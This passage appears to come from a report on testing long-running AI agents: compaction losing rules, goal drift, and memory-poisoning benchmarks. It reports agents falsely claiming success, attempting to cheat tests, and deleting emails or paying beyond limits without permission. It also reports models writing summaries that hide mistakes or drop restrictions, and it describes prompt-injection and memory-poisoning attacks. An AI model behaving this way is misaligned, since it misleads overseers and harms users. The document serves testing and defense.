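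A fourth task used a real tool loop, in which the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each point to learn where to go next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with 2 hops, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. The models are old (they include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku), so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they are useful for checking the *p*<sup>*n*</sup> formula. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 hops, so the formula predicts 76% with 16. The observed rate was 13%. The reported fractions suggest only 15 runs for each model and chain length, but the difference is too large to be chance. Either the risk per step rises, or something else goes wrong between 8 and 16 hops.

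Mittal found that the formula described the decline better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But in the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, so a constant risk is only an approximation.

The paper's projections for longer tasks aren't usable. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over 8 steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging separate curves for each model could give a number like 42%, because the strong models would keep the average up, but the paper describes a different calculation.

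*Vending-Bench* (2025), an older experiment, also looked for a link between breakdowns and full contexts. Its agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, and even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed badly in some runs. An agent would misunderstand its situation, for example by wrongly believing that an order had arrived, and then go into a loop or abandon the business. The models usually stagnated well after the context was full, which counts against a sudden failure at the moment it fills. Old or misleading material in the context could still have contributed gradually.

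### Results from longer benchmarks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 20 software tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each, such as porting Kubernetes from Go to Rust. They ran each of 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, for 1,300 runs in total. Agents had 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the longest used 877 million, but almost all of these were earlier text that the harness resent with each call. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

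This shows that the agents couldn't reliably do these tasks. Because the tasks have no short versions, we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from length.

The benchmark's most striking result on compaction has a similar problem. Among the scored runs with Terminus 2, an open-source harness, none of the 71 runs in which the harness compacted the history into a summary passed, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. If the compacted runs had the same 8.9% chance of passing, all 71 would fail only about once in 750 times. But the harness compacts only long runs, and runs get long when the task is hard or the agent is stuck, so the compacted runs may have failed for those reasons. Desai and colleagues partly addressed this in a separate analysis that ranked each task's runs by token use. The fifth with the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%, a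 much smaller difference. Testing whether compaction itself does damage would require choosing at random which histories to compact, as in version D above.

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses chains of up to five tasks that build on each other, such as adding features to a board game. It has 32 of these scenarios, and GPT-5.2 had the best average score, 56.5%. The tasks within a scenario get harder, so a low score on the fifth could come from its difficulty, an earlier mistake or the length of the session. The simulated user also tells the agent which criteria it failed and why, which gives it a chance to repair mistakes before the next task. A deployed agent working unattended would not get this feedback.

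The logs also show that the sessions were often shorter than described. Li, Shi and colleagues describe scenarios that require about 90 tool calls and hours of work, but individual models averaged between 21 and 105 rounds of tool calls and between 0.3 and 1.4 hours. A tester who wants to know how an agent performs after 90 calls should check how many runs got that far.

The harness had a large effect. On ten of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% with the benchmark's own harness and 71.3% with Anthropic's, while GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower with Anthropic's, dropping from 57.4% to 53.5%. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used 12 times as many tokens per run with OpenAI's harness as with Terminus 2. So a company can't assume that a model's result on a long benchmark will hold in its own harness, particularly if the two harnesses handle a full context differently.

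### Signs of failure in the logs

Long runs are expensive (a single SWE-Marathon run can cost hundreds of dollars), so it makes sense to learn more from each one than whether it passed. Loops, early stopping and false claims of completion are easy to look for.

The simplest measure of a loop is the longest series of consecutive identical tool calls, which reached 877 in one SWE-Marathon run. With Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% among runs with the shortest series to 3.2% among those with the longest. Agents also repeat calls after making other calls in between, and 32% of Terminus 2's calls repeated an earlier call in the same run with the same arguments. Some repetition is legitimate, such as checking whether a payment has gone through, so a high count is a reason to read the log but doesn't prove that the agent failed.

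*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares successful and failed runs of agents that had to get the code from published research papers working on a new machine. The time limits were only 10 to 60 minutes, so this isn't a test of very long sessions, but the same signs appear. After a command failed, agents waited or tried the same command again in 56.9% of cases in failed runs and 41.0% in successful runs. Successful agents more often read the error log or changed the command.

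Some apparent loops come from the way an agent uses its harness. GPT-5.3-Codex set a time limit on every shell command, while Gemini 3.1 Pro set one on only 2%. As a result, the shell tool often returned before Gemini's commands had finished, which made Gemini's logs longer without any more work being done.

To detect early stopping, the log should record whether the agent, a time limit, a call limit or a crash ended each run. In DeployBench, the agent itself ended 102 of the 181 failed runs. The share ranged from 5 of 27 failures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 42 of 47 for GPT-5.4-Mini. Crashes need a separate count because the agent may not have caused them. Of the 746 failed SWE-Marathon runs that Desai and colleagues examined in detail, 141 had crashed before the agent did anything.

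Such counts are hard to compare between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues attributed only 7.6% of the agents' failures to stopping too early and 31.4% to running out of time. But they had a separate category for agents that submitted code that didn't work, and many of the agents that stopped early in DeployBench would probably belong there. (Another 15.4% of the failures involved attempts to cheat the test, none of which succeeded.)

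Of the 102 agents that stopped early in DeployBench, 60 reported success. Only 74 runs in the whole experiment passed, so at least 44% of all reports of success were false.

The agents had often checked their work, but they had checked the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It wrote a small test with a toy model and reported success when the test passed. The paper's real experiment then stopped immediately because a required software package was missing. All 12 failed runs that GPT-5.3-Codex ended itself included a meaningful check of this kind, so a tester can't judge whether a run succeeded just by searching the log for a check.

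The refund company has an easier job, because each claim should match a particular tool call. If the agent tells Mei Davis that her refund is on its way, the log should contain a successful call to the refund tool with her order number and the right amount. A script can compare the agent's claims with the log after every session, even when the customer was satisfied.

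## Testing whether instructions survive a long session

An agent can finish a task and still break a rule, so a long test needs separate scores for completing the task and following instructions. OpenAI describes a long-running model that worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement, so a grader that counted only training steps would have recorded a success. But the model had been told to post its results only to Slack, and it opened a public pull request on GitHub instead because the benchmark's instructions ask for one.

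That model had two conflicting instructions, but in a long session an agent can break a limit even when no other instruction contradicts it. Suppose the refund agent is told at the start of a session that any refund above $200 needs a supervisor's approval, and after 150 calls it pays a customer $340 without asking anyone.

### Three ways to lose a limit

Compaction can remove the limit from the context. The harness writes the summary before anyone knows what the rest of the session will require, and a rule that hasn't mattered yet looks unimportant. *KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. If *C*(*H*) is the summary of a history *H*, then lossy compaction allows two different histories to have the same summary:

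*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

Suppose session *H*₁ contains the $200 limit and session *H*₂ doesn't, but both produce the same summary. Once only the summary remains, even a perfect agent can't tell from it which session it is in.

The rest of the context can also pull the agent towards another goal, even while the limit is still in the context. For example, if twenty customers in a row plead for a fast refund, the agent might start to treat speed as its main goal.

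Finally, the agent may continue a pattern of errors that began before it took over. For example, if a weaker model handled the first half of the session and issued five unapproved refunds, the agent may issue a sixth. A better summary of the rules might not prevent this, because the agent can know the limit and still copy the earlier refunds.

### A step-by-step test of one limit

1. State the limit once, at the start, in the same place as in deployment. If deployment puts it in a system message that the harness never compacts, the test should too.
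2. Give the agent ordinary work that doesn't involve the limit, such as small refunds. An agent that has to apply the rule every few calls keeps writing it back into its own context, which makes the test easier.
3. Trigger compaction with the deployed harness's own settings, and save the summary if it is readable.
4. Create a natural occasion to break the limit. Here, a customer asks for $340 back for a broken chair, and the refund tool would accept the call. The tester shouldn't ask whether the agent remembers its limits, since the question is itself a reminder.
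5. Check the tool calls to see whether the agent paid without approval. Record separately whether it did what the customer needed, which in this case means sending the request to a supervisor.

The late result means little without comparisons:

| Version | What comes before the $340 request | When the agent hears the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early | nothing | at the start |
| Late | 150 calls of ordinary work and a compaction | at the start |
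| Restated | the same as Late | at the start and just before the request |
| No limit | the same as Late | never |

The difference in breaches between Early and Late is the total effect of the long session. If restating the limit brings breaches back down to the Early level, the agent still obeys the rule when it can see it. If breaches continue, something else in the context is causing them. The version with no limit shows whether the agent would exceed the limit if it had never been told about it. An agent that always consults a supervisor about large refunds would stay within the limit in all four versions, so the test could not measure how well it remembers instructions.

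As in the test of task success, a fifth version without compaction lets the tester separate the effect of the summary from the effect of session length. The tester should also include large refunds that a supervisor has already approved, because otherwise an agent that refuses every refund would appear to follow the instructions perfectly.

Sixty independent Late sessions without a breach would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate at about 5%. Running those sessions would take roughly 9,000 tool calls.

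### How often summaries omit rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured task scores and lost rules in the same kind of long run. They used one open-source harness, OpenCode, throughout and varied its compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This avoids the problem with the SWE-Marathon logs, where only the long and often troubled runs had compactions. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

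Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. The experiment used only a few tasks, with two runs per task and setting, so it could have missed smaller effects.

The rules fared much worse. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program, the first message forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything derived from the original. A language-model judge found that the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so later summaries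 can't recover a lost rule. Some of the rise could also come from the mix of models, which may differ between runs that reach a first summary and runs that reach a thirtieth. The models differ a lot in how many rules they omit per summary, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. The agent's progress is in files it can reread after a compaction, but the rules exist only in the context. The researchers checked this idea on 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The refund agent has the same problem, because it can look up an order again but not the $200 limit.

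Overall, those real summaries kept 81% of the instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a far lower figure, 17%, for limits they inserted into long histories. Part of the difference comes from how they built their test. They made many of the histories by joining separate conversations to reach about 100,000 tokens, and the chat histories combined 128 conversations on average. A limit from the first conversation may well look irrelevant by the last. But they also tested limits that occurred naturally in coding tasks, without any joining, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of those. Their compactors were mostly small or open-weight models, which probably explains some of the remaining difference.

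In their tests, retention reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens of tool-use history and fell as the history grew towards 100,000. Limits near the end of the history also mostly survived better than limits at the beginning. A tester who tries to save money by forcing a compaction after ten calls will therefore overestimate retention.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

An agent may behave well even without the rule, so a summary that omits it doesn't prove that the agent broke it. Wang and colleagues tested the behavior directly, using an agent based on gpt-oss-120b that had to suggest emails for deletion. The user told it "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed.

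The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30. When the user repeated the limit in the first message after compaction, it did so in 13. The message urging the agent on came only after compaction, so the zero is not fully comparable with the other two numbers. The 100 sessions also came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the message each, so they are less informative than 100 independent sessions.

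The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the limit (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%). Losing the limit matters, but the 13 breaches after a reminder need another explanation. In one reported session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. After a summary like that, a reminder of the limit leaves the agent with conflicting instructions.

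*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar comparison on seven models with nine rules. Each episode states a rule, adds harmless work and ends with a request that the agent can't fulfil without breaking the rule. A program then checks the agent's tool call. In 189 episodes with the full context, no agent broke a rule. Agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes after one compaction, and in 47% when they were never given it.

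Almost all of the increase came from company rules that no model could guess, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 limit on purchases. Breaches of these rules rose from 0% to 50%. Breaches of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, rose by only 6 percentage points, because the models mostly refuse requests to break those norms anyway. A test that relies on an obviously dangerous request will therefore tend to miss the increase.

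Chen edited the summaries to show that the missing rule caused the breaches. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary lacked it and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with loss of control in 87% of runs after a summary that omitted the limits and in none with either the full context or a summary that kept them. These comparisons are stronger evidence than sorting naturally written summaries into good and bad ones, because those summaries may also differ in other ways.

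The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. So a company that switches to a cheaper summarizer should repeat the test even if the agent stays the same.

The 30% figure depends on deliberately short summaries. As the word limit rose from 15 to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and breaches fell from 28% to 7%. *Governance Decay* is also a single-author preprint, and its check that length alone does no harm used a context of only 5,900 tokens, which is weak evidence about a session of 500,000.

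The effect of compaction depended on where the rule was stored. Compaction caused no additional breaches when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised the breach rate by 50 points when the rule was in an ordinary user message and by 45 points when it was in a memory entry. Chen also had the harness copy the rule back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced breaches to zero. The agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions with this protection.

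An agent in a long run can break a rule before losing it from its context. In the ProgramBench runs that Salle and colleagues examined, agents started to cheat before the first compaction, when all three rules were still present. Cheating could even cause the loss, because an agent that is already cheating may have less reason to write the rule into its summary. To tell whether the breach or the loss came first, a tester has to record when the first breach occurred.

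### Drift with the instruction still in place

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose goal remained in context. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages and news urged them to favor companies with low emissions. The drift score ranged from 0 (all the money in the right stocks) to 1 (all of it in the wrong ones). Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, stayed at 0 apart from small fluctuations.

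The result changed when the newer models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All of these runs continued the same GPT-4o-mini session, and the models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents. Menon and colleagues also suggest, based on experiments in a simulated emergency room, that the effect depends heavily on the environment.

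An agent's own history can have the same effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly required the whole budget, including stocks the model already held, to serve the goal. A tester should first rule out unclear instructions by checking that the Early version produces almost no breaches.

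A short test of whether models follow the system prompt didn't predict which ones would drift. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message right after it. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B did next best, although it was among the models that inherited drift most easily. The Gemini models did very badly on this test but better in some of the long ones.

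*Drift No More?* (Dongre et al., 2025) describes drift that settles at an equilibrium instead of growing throughout the conversation. This is compatible with the other results, but it is reassuring only if the drift settles at a low level. The losses on ProgramBench also level off, but only when nearly all three rules are gone. We also can't infer from an equilibrium in ordinary conversation what happens when a compaction suddenly removes a rule. A tester can look for leveling off by placing the same occasion to apply a rule after 50, 100 and 150 calls in different sessions.

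*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a faster failure in runs of at most ten turns. It tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four tasks with access to files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete a patient's record for fun. One agent refused and called the request unethical, but then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. The runs are too short to show the effects of a long session, but they show why the score should be based on the agent's tool calls and not on what it writes.

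Yu and colleagues' main measure subtracts a score for safe actions from a score for safe words. The result is zero both for an agent that refuses and does nothing and for one that agrees and deletes the record. They say the measure doesn't directly capture drift over time. For the refund agent, it is better to report the breach rate on its own and, separately, how often the agent had just promised to respect the limit.

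### Instructions that an agent adds to its own summaries

A summary can also contain instructions that nobody gave. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behavior by its models during training or evaluation. In one, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, an unreleased GPT-6 Astra model put unrelated instructions into 27 of its own context summaries. The instructions were to disregard its usual restrictions and take on a new identity. OpenAI said that the reports describe individual cases and don't indicate how often such behavior occurs across its models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

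In another of the six cases, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into its summaries to hide mistakes from the user during a training run, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that it often followed them. TRT Haber reports that this affected 2.15% of summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes the behavior to misleading answers having earned higher rewards in training.

A tester should therefore compare each summary with the original instructions, checking for limits that have disappeared and orders that have no source in the session. At a rate of 2.15%, a tester would need about 140 independent summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

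## Testing persistent memory, with and without an attacker

A false entry in persistent memory can affect every later session until someone removes it, whereas an instruction lost in compaction affects only the rest of one session. The false entry may also harm a customer who had nothing to do with the session that produced it. A test therefore needs at least two sessions, one in which the agent can store the entry and a later one in which the entry can do damage.

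### The path of a memory entry

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the shop now takes back opened cosmetics, which isn't true. When the session ends, the memory system may save the claim. A week later, another customer wants to return an opened lipstick. For the saved claim to cause a wrong refund, the entry must have survived later rewriting, the system must retrieve it, and the agent must act on it. Somebody may eventually notice the entry and remove it, ideally without deleting correct ones.

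Memory systems handle these stages differently. The simplest keep the raw conversations and search them for passages that resemble the new request. Others use a language model to extract individual facts, write linked notes or maintain a summary that goes into every prompt. Except in systems that use such a summary, the agent usually sees only a few entries at a time, so a false entry can stay in memory for months without any effect.

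A wrong refund doesn't show which stage failed. It also doesn't show that anyone attacked the agent, because memories go wrong without help.

### Memory failures without an attacker

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu and colleagues used the AgingBench benchmark to measure the failures described earlier (lost details, crowding by similar entries, outdated facts and damage from maintenance) with no attacker present. They generated long histories for six kinds of work, such as research and software planning. Because they planted the facts themselves, they knew when each one appeared, when it changed and which similar facts competed with it. They tested ten memory systems with six models in over 400 runs, each lasting 50 to 200 sessions. In the main experiment, the agent answered questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, and a program checked the answers against a key.

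The table shows five of the ten systems. The first number in each cell is for GPT-6 Luna and the second for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still in memory | Changed facts answered with an old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history with search | 0% / 0% | 37 / 29 points | 54% / 56% |
| Running summary | 56% / 60% | 21 / 24 points | 13% / 35% |
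| Notes the model manages itself | 9% / 1% | 3 / 3 points | 6% / 4% |
| SimpleMem | 0% / 0% | 11 / 4 points | 9% / 6% |
| Mem0 | 8% / 24% | 18 / 27 points | 35% / 22% |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they often retrieve the wrong one or an old version. Systems that rewrite their memory within a word limit have the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that no system is best on every measure, but self-managed notes came close with Claude Haiku 5.5. With the much older GPT-4o-mini, the same kind of notes lost 76% of the facts, so a result for a memory system is not very informative without the name of the model that writes the entries.

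A newer model isn't always better at retaining facts. One system that repeatedly consolidates its memory lost 30% of the facts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88% with Haiku 5.5. A company that upgrades its model should therefore repeat the memory test, even if the new model does better on everything else.

Most of these errors are hard to notice in use. When the right fact didn't reach the agent, it rarely said that it didn't know, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The prompt asked only for a value, which discourages an agent from admitting ignorance. The errors were more common when the agent had to use a memory instead of reporting it. Drafting an email to "my gym" is harder than saying which gym the user goes to, because the request doesn't say what to look up. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete.

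To locate the failing stage, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent used its memory normally, with accuracy *A*₁. In the second, they handed it the stored entries that contained the answer and its competitors, so that retrieval couldn't fail (*A*₂). In the third, they handed it the matching passages from the original history, so that storage couldn't fail either (*A*₃). The differences between the accuracies then give

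retrieval error = *A*₂ − *A*₁

writing error = *A*₃ − *A*₂

error in use = 1 − *A*₃

If the refund agent scored 60%, 75% and 95%, 15 points of its error would come from retrieval, 20 from writing and 5 from misusing the information it was given. A better model for answering customers could recover only the last 5 points. Zhu and colleagues use such a profile to identify the stage likely at fault, not to divide the error exactly among causes, because the stages can interact.

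### True memories applied to the wrong task

An accurate, up-to-date memory can also be harmful. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* describes an agent with a stored memory that a user likes to skim novels. When this user asks the agent to merge a large product catalog, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They wrote 105 professional tasks and ran each one with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed a personal trait such as impatience or thrift. None of the memories were legitimately relevant to the task. For each task, they listed the settings that mattered and calculated the share that changed from the value chosen without memory to a worse one. Depending on the model, this degradation rate was between 0.05 and 0.12 with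 neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with trait memories. All eight models showed the effect, and it persisted when three common memory frameworks stored and retrieved the memories. The frameworks often dropped the personal context, so a story about skimming novels could come back as a general preference for speed.

These rates describe a worst case. A language model had up to four attempts to revise each scenario to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and Dabas and colleagues kept the attempt that produced the most. Some of the effect also came from shared vocabulary, such as a memory about doing things quickly and a setting called "quick". When the researchers swapped the memories between scenarios so that the words no longer matched, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

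Publicly available tools also have this problem. An automated scan of 6,062 public MCP tools flagged 608 as having susceptible settings. Dabas and colleagues could induce drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and in 3 of 50 others. In one case, a GitLab setting changed from private to public, which would have exposed code subject to health-privacy law.

Both studies matter for anyone who tests attacks on memory. Suppose a refund agent pays a wrong amount in 20% of sessions after a tester plants a false entry in its memory, but also in 12% of sessions when the extra entry is harmless. The attack then accounts for only 8 of those 20 percentage points.

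Some attacks depend on an ordinary memory failure. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who puts a payment procedure in a PDF and marks it valid until June 30. If the memory system stores the procedure without its expiry date, the agent sends a payment to an obsolete account in July. An honest supplier's PDF could cause the same mistake.

### How harm accumulates over later sessions

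For a poisoned entry to cause harm, the agent has to store it, the memory system has to retrieve it, and the agent has to act on it. Let *w* be the probability that the agent stores the entry. Let *a* be the probability that, once the entry is in memory, a given later session both retrieves it and acts on it. The probability of at least one harmful action in *n* later sessions is then

*w* · (1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

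If *w* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.2, this is 10% after one later session and about 45% after ten. It can never exceed 50%, because half the time there is nothing in memory to retrieve. A one-session test would show no delayed harm, because it has no later session in which the entry could take effect.

The formula assumes that *a* stays the same and that, once the entry is in memory, the later sessions are independent of each other. Either assumption may not hold. For example, the agent might act on one in five of the stored entries in every session and never act on the rest. The probability of harm would then be 10% after one session and still 10% after ten. Entries can also have less effect as the memory fills up, or spread when the agent acts on them and stores what it did.

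Dependence between sessions affects whether the harm is spread over many deployments or repeated in a few, but not the expected number of harmful sessions, which is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 in this example. The refund company should care about both the expected number and the distribution, because ten wrong refunds from one agent are easier to notice and stop than one each from ten agents.

### How three benchmarks build multi-session tests

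Early attacks required more access to the memory. AgentPoison (2024) inserted malicious records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base, while MINJA (2025) inserted them through ordinary queries, according to the summary in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In most newer benchmarks, the agent encounters the hostile content while it works. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents the third benchmark in this comparison.

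| | MemoryDojo | MemHarmBench | MemSecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 155 sequences of tasks | 288 cases | 310 cases |
| Where the poison enters | one tool result | outside content, or the task instruction itself | a file, other outside content or a user's message |
| Later sessions | 2 to 59 | one | one, plus a separate repair session |
| Stages scored | storage, retrieval, spread, action | storage, action | storage, retrieval, adoption, consequence, repair |
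| Repair tested | no | no | yes |
| Systems tested | 5 memory systems, 4 models | 2 agents, each with 2 models | 2 harnesses, 4 memory systems, 3 models |

MemoryDojo is the test closest to a long deployment. It joins AgentDojo's separate tasks into sequences and carries the memory and simulated accounts from one session to the next. The memory system processes every session when it ends, including the one with the poisoned tool result. Nobody asks the agent to remember anything, so such requests don't inflate the storage rate.

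In MemHarmBench, by contrast, the agent's first task explicitly includes adopting a workflow convention. If the agent stores nothing, it gets one more prompt in the same session. Only the cases with a stored rule continue to the second session, after the experimenters remove the original document. This is a good way to measure what agents do with a stored rule, but not how often a passing remark in a document would end up in memory.

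MemSecBench makes two copies of the agent's memory after the first session. It uses one in an ordinary later task and the other in a repair session, so the later task can't change the memory that the agent has to repair. The later task is supposed not to mention memory, but in Chen and colleagues' case study it asks the agent to search its memory. If many cases do this, the benchmark will overestimate the retrieval rate in deployments where users simply ask for what they want.

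### Results by memory system

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. They used an ordinary version of the poison and a stronger version that a language model had revised for each memory system. The first four columns of numbers are for the ordinary version.

| Memory system | Runs that stored it | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that acted on it | Runs with at least one such action | The same, stronger version |
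|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 67% |

Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time but differed in how often they retrieved it, so a test that measured only storage would have rated them as equally bad. Graphiti stores whole episodes but returns short statements about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the poison was in the stored episode but not in the returned statements. When the poison reached the agent, the agent acted on it about a quarter of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0.

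The independence assumption fails badly for Letta. The agent acted on the poison in 15.3% of later tasks. Every run had at least two later tasks, so if tasks were independent at that rate, at least 28% of runs would include such an action (1 − 0.847²). Only 16.7% did. The harm was concentrated in a minority of runs, in which the agent acted on the poison repeatedly. Letta loads a core block of memory into every session, so an entry that gets into the block is always present, which would explain the repetition.

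In sequences that mixed several kinds of work, the rate of harmful actions fell as more sessions passed after the poisoned one, for every system except Letta. Letta's rate stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions.

The ranking changed again when Yang and colleagues loaded the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the first task. Letta then produced no harmful later actions, whereas Memora still did in 45% of runs. Starting with an empty memory is therefore another convenience of short tests that can mislead, and it made Letta look much riskier than it was with a fuller memory.

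Measuring the agent's immediate reaction to the poison can't replace running the later sessions. With A-MEM and the stronger version, the agent obeyed the poison in the poisoned session in 19% of runs but acted on the memory entry in 44% of later tasks.

### Results by model and harness

MemHarmBench compares two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had stored a rule from outside content, OpenClaw followed it in 75% of cases with GPT-5 and 76% with Gemini. Claude Code followed it in 63% with GPT-5 and 59% with Gemini. Changing the agent made more difference than changing the model, although both models are old.

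These rates measure *a*, not the success rate of the whole attack. If an agent stored such rules half the time and followed 70% of the stored ones, the attack would succeed in 35% of cases. Wang and colleagues also note that the second session may inherit saved state other than the memory, so they don't attribute the whole effect to memory.

In 56% of the cases with a stored rule, the agent followed the attacker's rule, completed the user's task and showed no unusual behavior such as looping. A grader that checks only whether the report exists and has all its sections would pass these runs. In one example, the agent produces the expense summary the user asked for but names the wrong company as the recipient of the money.

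A smaller experiment in MemHarmBench has a cleaner design. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, visited a simulated web shop once, and only its own memory files carried over to the next session. The agent later chose what the attacker wanted in 40% of runs when an image on the page contained the hostile instruction, 42.5% when the page contained it as text, and 2.5% when the image was harmless, which is the baseline.

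In each of the two attacked conditions, the agent made the attacker's choice in six runs where the memory check had found no stored rule. Either the check missed something or the attack influenced the agent by another route. Tests that run the second session only when the check is positive, such as MemSecBench and the main part of MemHarmBench, cannot detect such cases.

In MemSecBench, the malicious content reached memory in 84% of cases, and the agent later retrieved it in 76%, adopted it in 54% and caused the specified harm in 50%. The largest drop, 22 points, was between retrieval and adoption. Averaged over the eight combinations of harness and memory system, the full attack succeeded in 58% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 53% with GPT-5.5 and 40% with MiniMax-M3. Each case ran only once per configuration, and a language model judged most of the stages. The model judge agreed with human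 annotators about 91% of the time, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

### Repairs that delete too much

Averages over the three models show that resistance to attack and ease of repair are separate properties:

| Memory system | Attack succeeded, OpenClaw | Attack succeeded, Hermes | Repair succeeded, OpenClaw | Repair succeeded, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 52% | 53% | 68% | 45% |
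| Mem0 | 44% | 57% | 62% | 51% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43% | 55% | 60% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 50% | 48% | 90% | 31% |

A-MEM was the easiest memory system to repair in one harness and the hardest in the other, although the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate in both. The risk of a memory system also depends on the harness, so a company has to test the combination that it plans to deploy.

A repair counted as successful only if the harmful content was gone or neutralized and every required harmless memory was still present. In the repair session, the agent got a general request that didn't identify the bad entry. It removed the harmful content in 86% of cases but met both conditions in only 56%. In most failures, the agent removed the harmful content but also lost a required harmless memory. If Chen and colleagues had checked only whether the bad entry was gone, an agent that erased its entire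 memory would have had a perfect score.

The MemoryDojo results suggest that removing one entry may not be enough. In about 40% of the later A-MEM tasks that retrieved the ordinary version of the poison, at least some of it came from entries written or rewritten after the poisoned session. An agent that follows a false rule may record that it did so, and the record then looks like a precedent. Testers should therefore try the repair both right after the attack and after several later sessions, then repeat the harmful task to see whether a copy of the poison survived.

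### Storing a rule without acting on it

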